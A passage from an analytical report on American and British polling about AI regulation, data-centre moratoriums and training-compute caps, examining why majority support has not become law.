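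The alternative a question offers explains more of the results. It accounts for the gap between 21% and 63%, and probably for some of the disagreement about data centres. In May 2026 Heatmap asked 4,118 registered voters about a nationwide halt to data centre construction, and 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans supported it. Earlier that month Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to choose between a candidate who wanted to ban new data centres because of their energy and water use and one who wanted to build them for jobs and tax revenue. The first candidate received 41% and the second 42%.

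A halt therefore won easily when voters were asked about it alone, and tied when they had to give up jobs and revenue to get it. The comparison isn't exact, because "ban" sounds more permanent than "halt" and Napolitan had just described data centres favourably. Still, other sponsors have found that answers change when the alternative is more attractive. *Americans receptive to local data centers powered by clean energy* (America Is All In, 2026) reports that people were open to centres powered by wind and solar.

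The 2023 reporting rule fits the explanation less well, since 71% wanted stronger monitoring even though AIPI offered other answers. The Sentience Institute's question on a global ban offered no alternative, so it can't be used to test the explanation.

### Opposing arguments and sponsors

One-sided descriptions have produced some of the largest differences between polls. Support for SB 1047 was 62% when voters heard both sides and 28% when they heard only the case against. Napolitan's survey slanted the other way, describing a data centre as a facility behind the high-speed internet used for remote work, education, telehealth and streaming, without mentioning AI, electricity or water. After hearing this description, 49% favoured one in their community and 40% opposed it, in the same month that Heatmap found more than 70% opposed. Differences in sampling may explain some of this gap of more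 than 30 points, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

Hearing a fair objection seems to matter much less. In the University of Maryland surveys, 74% still favoured disclosure by AI companies after reading two arguments against it, and 74% still wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons after hearing that it could help America's enemies. The lead for SB 1047 narrowed when respondents heard fuller objections, but supporters still outnumbered opponents. In November, voters approved limits on data centres after real campaigns.

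Changing even a background detail in a question can make polls hard to compare. The Daily Reporter (2026) reports that Marquette's October 2025 question on data centres mentioned Microsoft abandoning a project after local opposition, while the July 2026 version said only that developers had proposed several large centres. The share of Wisconsin voters who thought the costs outweighed the benefits rose from 55% to 76% between those two polls. It reached 78% in August, according to The Center Square. It is unclear how much of the 21-point rise between October and July came from the new wording.

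Sponsorship looks important in California, where a co-sponsor of SB 1047 reported the highest support and a memo with no named client reported the lowest. Elsewhere, a poll's sponsor is a poor guide to its results. Ipsos, which had no stake in the matter, found about as much support for Biden's order as AIPI did. AIPI campaigns for caution, yet it reported that only 21% preferred a ban to standards. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* found 52% opposed to data centres near where people live, well below the figure in several polls without a campaign group as sponsor. Sponsors appear to influence results mainly through the questions they choose.

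### Worry about AI's speed

In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

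Campaigners could easily quote the 64% as support for a training cap, but the question didn't propose any measure. AIPI's June survey gives a rough idea of how many want a halt. Suppose that all of the 21% who preferred a temporary ban to mandatory standards also think AI is moving too fast:

21 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.33

At most a third of the worried group would then choose a ban over standards. The two polls questioned different people in different months, so this is only an estimate. The share rises only to 47% if we use the 30% who chose a pause in the Quinnipiac poll.

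Support for a specific measure can also change independently of general worry about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to a nearby data centre rose by 12 points in four months, to 61%. Over the same period, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly, nor did the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it (68%). Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) show that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose local data centres. General worry therefore helps predict who opposes a data centre, but can't explain why opposition grew so quickly.

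The AP-NORC poll also suggests that Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the pace of AI development than about human control of AI. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, while most people in both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control. Republicans might therefore accept a reporting rule presented as a way to keep control of AI more readily than a cap presented as a way to slow it down.

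### What officials have told pollsters

The best survey of American officials covers those in counties, cities and townships. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

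The officials also judged a list of specific policies. Eighty percent supported stricter data privacy rules, and 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. The list did not include a reporting threshold or a compute cap. The item closest to compute was a subsidy for making chips and advanced AI hardware in the United States, which would increase the supply of computing power.

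At the time, 57% of these officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. Three years later, hundreds of local governments had restricted data centres. Some of these officials may have had to vote on the data centres AI runs on well before they expected to make any decisions about AI.

State legislators are harder to survey than voters. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, invited 7,355 of them in December 2021, and 129 offices replied. About 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties disagreed about how to regulate it. Of the roughly 43 Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation to something looser, compared with only 38% of Republicans.

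The same authors followed two laws through the Illinois legislature that help show how lawmakers react to reporting requirements. In 2019, both parties supported a bill that made employers tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of those employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. It had no enforcement provisions, but some Republicans voted against it and critics called it a burden on small businesses. Race was already a partisan subject, so a requirement to report training compute might meet less resistance, but the case shows that lawmakers can consider even a simple reporting requirement excessive.

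A newer poll covers 40 members of Ohio's legislature. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), 73% of the Democrats wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation, while 40% of the Republicans preferred state regulation and 28% preferred federal. The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which each Democrat accounts for about seven percentage points of the party's result, so the poll is little more than anecdotal evidence.

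There is no comparable opinion poll of Congress, but in NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans appeared generally positive about AI, while nearly 60% of the Democrats appeared generally critical. Mathur acknowledges that the sorting was subjective. When she asked members to check their category, so many Democratic offices objected to "critical" that about a dozen members moved out of that category.

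Surveys of congressional staff focus mostly on who should regulate. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% of aides in one survey wanted both federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. The public affairs firm Povaddo surveyed 301 lawmakers, staff, advocates and analysts for *The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026) and found that 92% of the Americans and 70% of the Europeans wanted stronger regulation. Europeans already had the AI Act, which may be why fewer of them wanted more.

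YouGov polled 108 British members of parliament in May 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reports that only 6% were confident that existing regulators could govern AI.

None of these surveys appears to have included a question about training compute. They show that many officials want AI regulated, but they give no direct evidence on whether those officials would accept a 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold, let alone a cap.

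### Why majorities haven't produced caps

The gap between public opinion and law is somewhat smaller than it looks, because most voters in AIPI's survey preferred mandatory standards to a ban. A legislature that passes safety rules without capping training, roughly as California, New York and the EU have done, may be giving those voters their first choice. It is harder to explain why the United States has no federal reporting law, and why Congress hasn't voted on a pause that many people would prefer to no regulation.

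Low salience is a good explanation for the difference between training runs and data centres. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues. But 61% disliked leaders who supported data centres in their area, and only 8% liked them. Politicians noticed this opposition. In May, Governor Hochul still called data centres "a local decision for municipalities", according to Heatmap, but by mid-July, with an election approaching, she had signed a statewide pause.

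Salience can't fully explain what officials do, because California passed SB 53 and the EU passed the AI Act without many voters demanding a compute threshold. When few voters are paying attention, officials can ignore majority opinion, but they are also free to regulate. Their choice then depends more on who else is trying to persuade them.

That gives industry a chance to influence lawmakers. SB 1047 fits this explanation best, since several large developers opposed it and Newsom vetoed it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that AI companies' campaign spending "obviously affects members of Congress". Lawmakers may also depend on companies for basic knowledge. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues that Congress needs its own experts to rely less on industry briefings.

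Industry influence was much weaker once voters cared. The data centre trade group ran advertising campaigns in at least eight states. Its campaign in Texas included a video with more than 12 million views, but the state then elected a governor who had promised a pause. Lobbying by Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI also failed to stop SB 53.

Companies may have more influence over what kind of law passes than over whether one does. In Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said in 2023 that OpenAI had asked for regulation only of models above a threshold that would exclude everything it already sold. More recently, OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements, including rules for when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. That makes it harder to blame a united industry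 for the lack of a federal law, though a company can support rules in general and still fight a particular bill.

Fear of China seems to influence officials more than it influences voters. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in September 2023, AIPI tested five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China, and a majority rejected each one. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly less than half of Americans considered competing with China a highly important goal for AI policy.

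Many Republicans in Congress, by contrast, told NOTUS that the United States had to keep pace with China, and some Democrats shared the concern. President Trump has given the same reason for opposing a slowdown. Competition with China better explains why there is no training cap than why there is no reporting law, since reporting need not slow training. It also doesn't explain why the EU has no cap, since opponents of the EU's rules worried at least as much about American competitors.

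Voters and officials both have doubts about workability. According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that the US government can regulate AI, and 59% have little or no confidence that companies can develop it responsibly. Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A politician who proposes a powerful new regulator can therefore expect voters to support the aim but distrust almost any agency chosen to carry it out.

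People still want rules despite these doubts, which probably weaken the case for a strict cap more than the case for reporting. An agency that handles reports badly wastes some paperwork, but one that enforces a cap badly could halt useful research or miss a dangerous run.

The cases also suggest an explanation that has little to do with public opinion: one person can often block or reverse a measure. Trump revoked the 2023 order alone, and governors vetoed SB 1047, Maine's moratorium and Vermont's data-centre bill after legislatures passed them. The White House has also discouraged new state laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes attempts to override them with federal law, an executive order directing agencies to challenge them, and direct pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah. But one person can also impose a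 measure, as the governors of New York, Texas and Oregon did when they imposed their pauses without waiting for a new law.

Britain is a useful check on whether Trump or American campaign finance explains the gap between voters and officials, because it has neither. In a 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 73% of Britons favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence and 71% supported licensing (ControlAI, *2025 Poll Results*). The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models. Some 20 months later it had published neither a bill nor a consultation (Computer Weekly, *The upcoming King's Speech*).

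In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence and monitor the resources needed to build it. More than 70 MPs and peers have backed a ban, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill and was exploring narrower measures on national security. Features unique to American politics therefore can't fully explain why popular limits on AI fail to become law.
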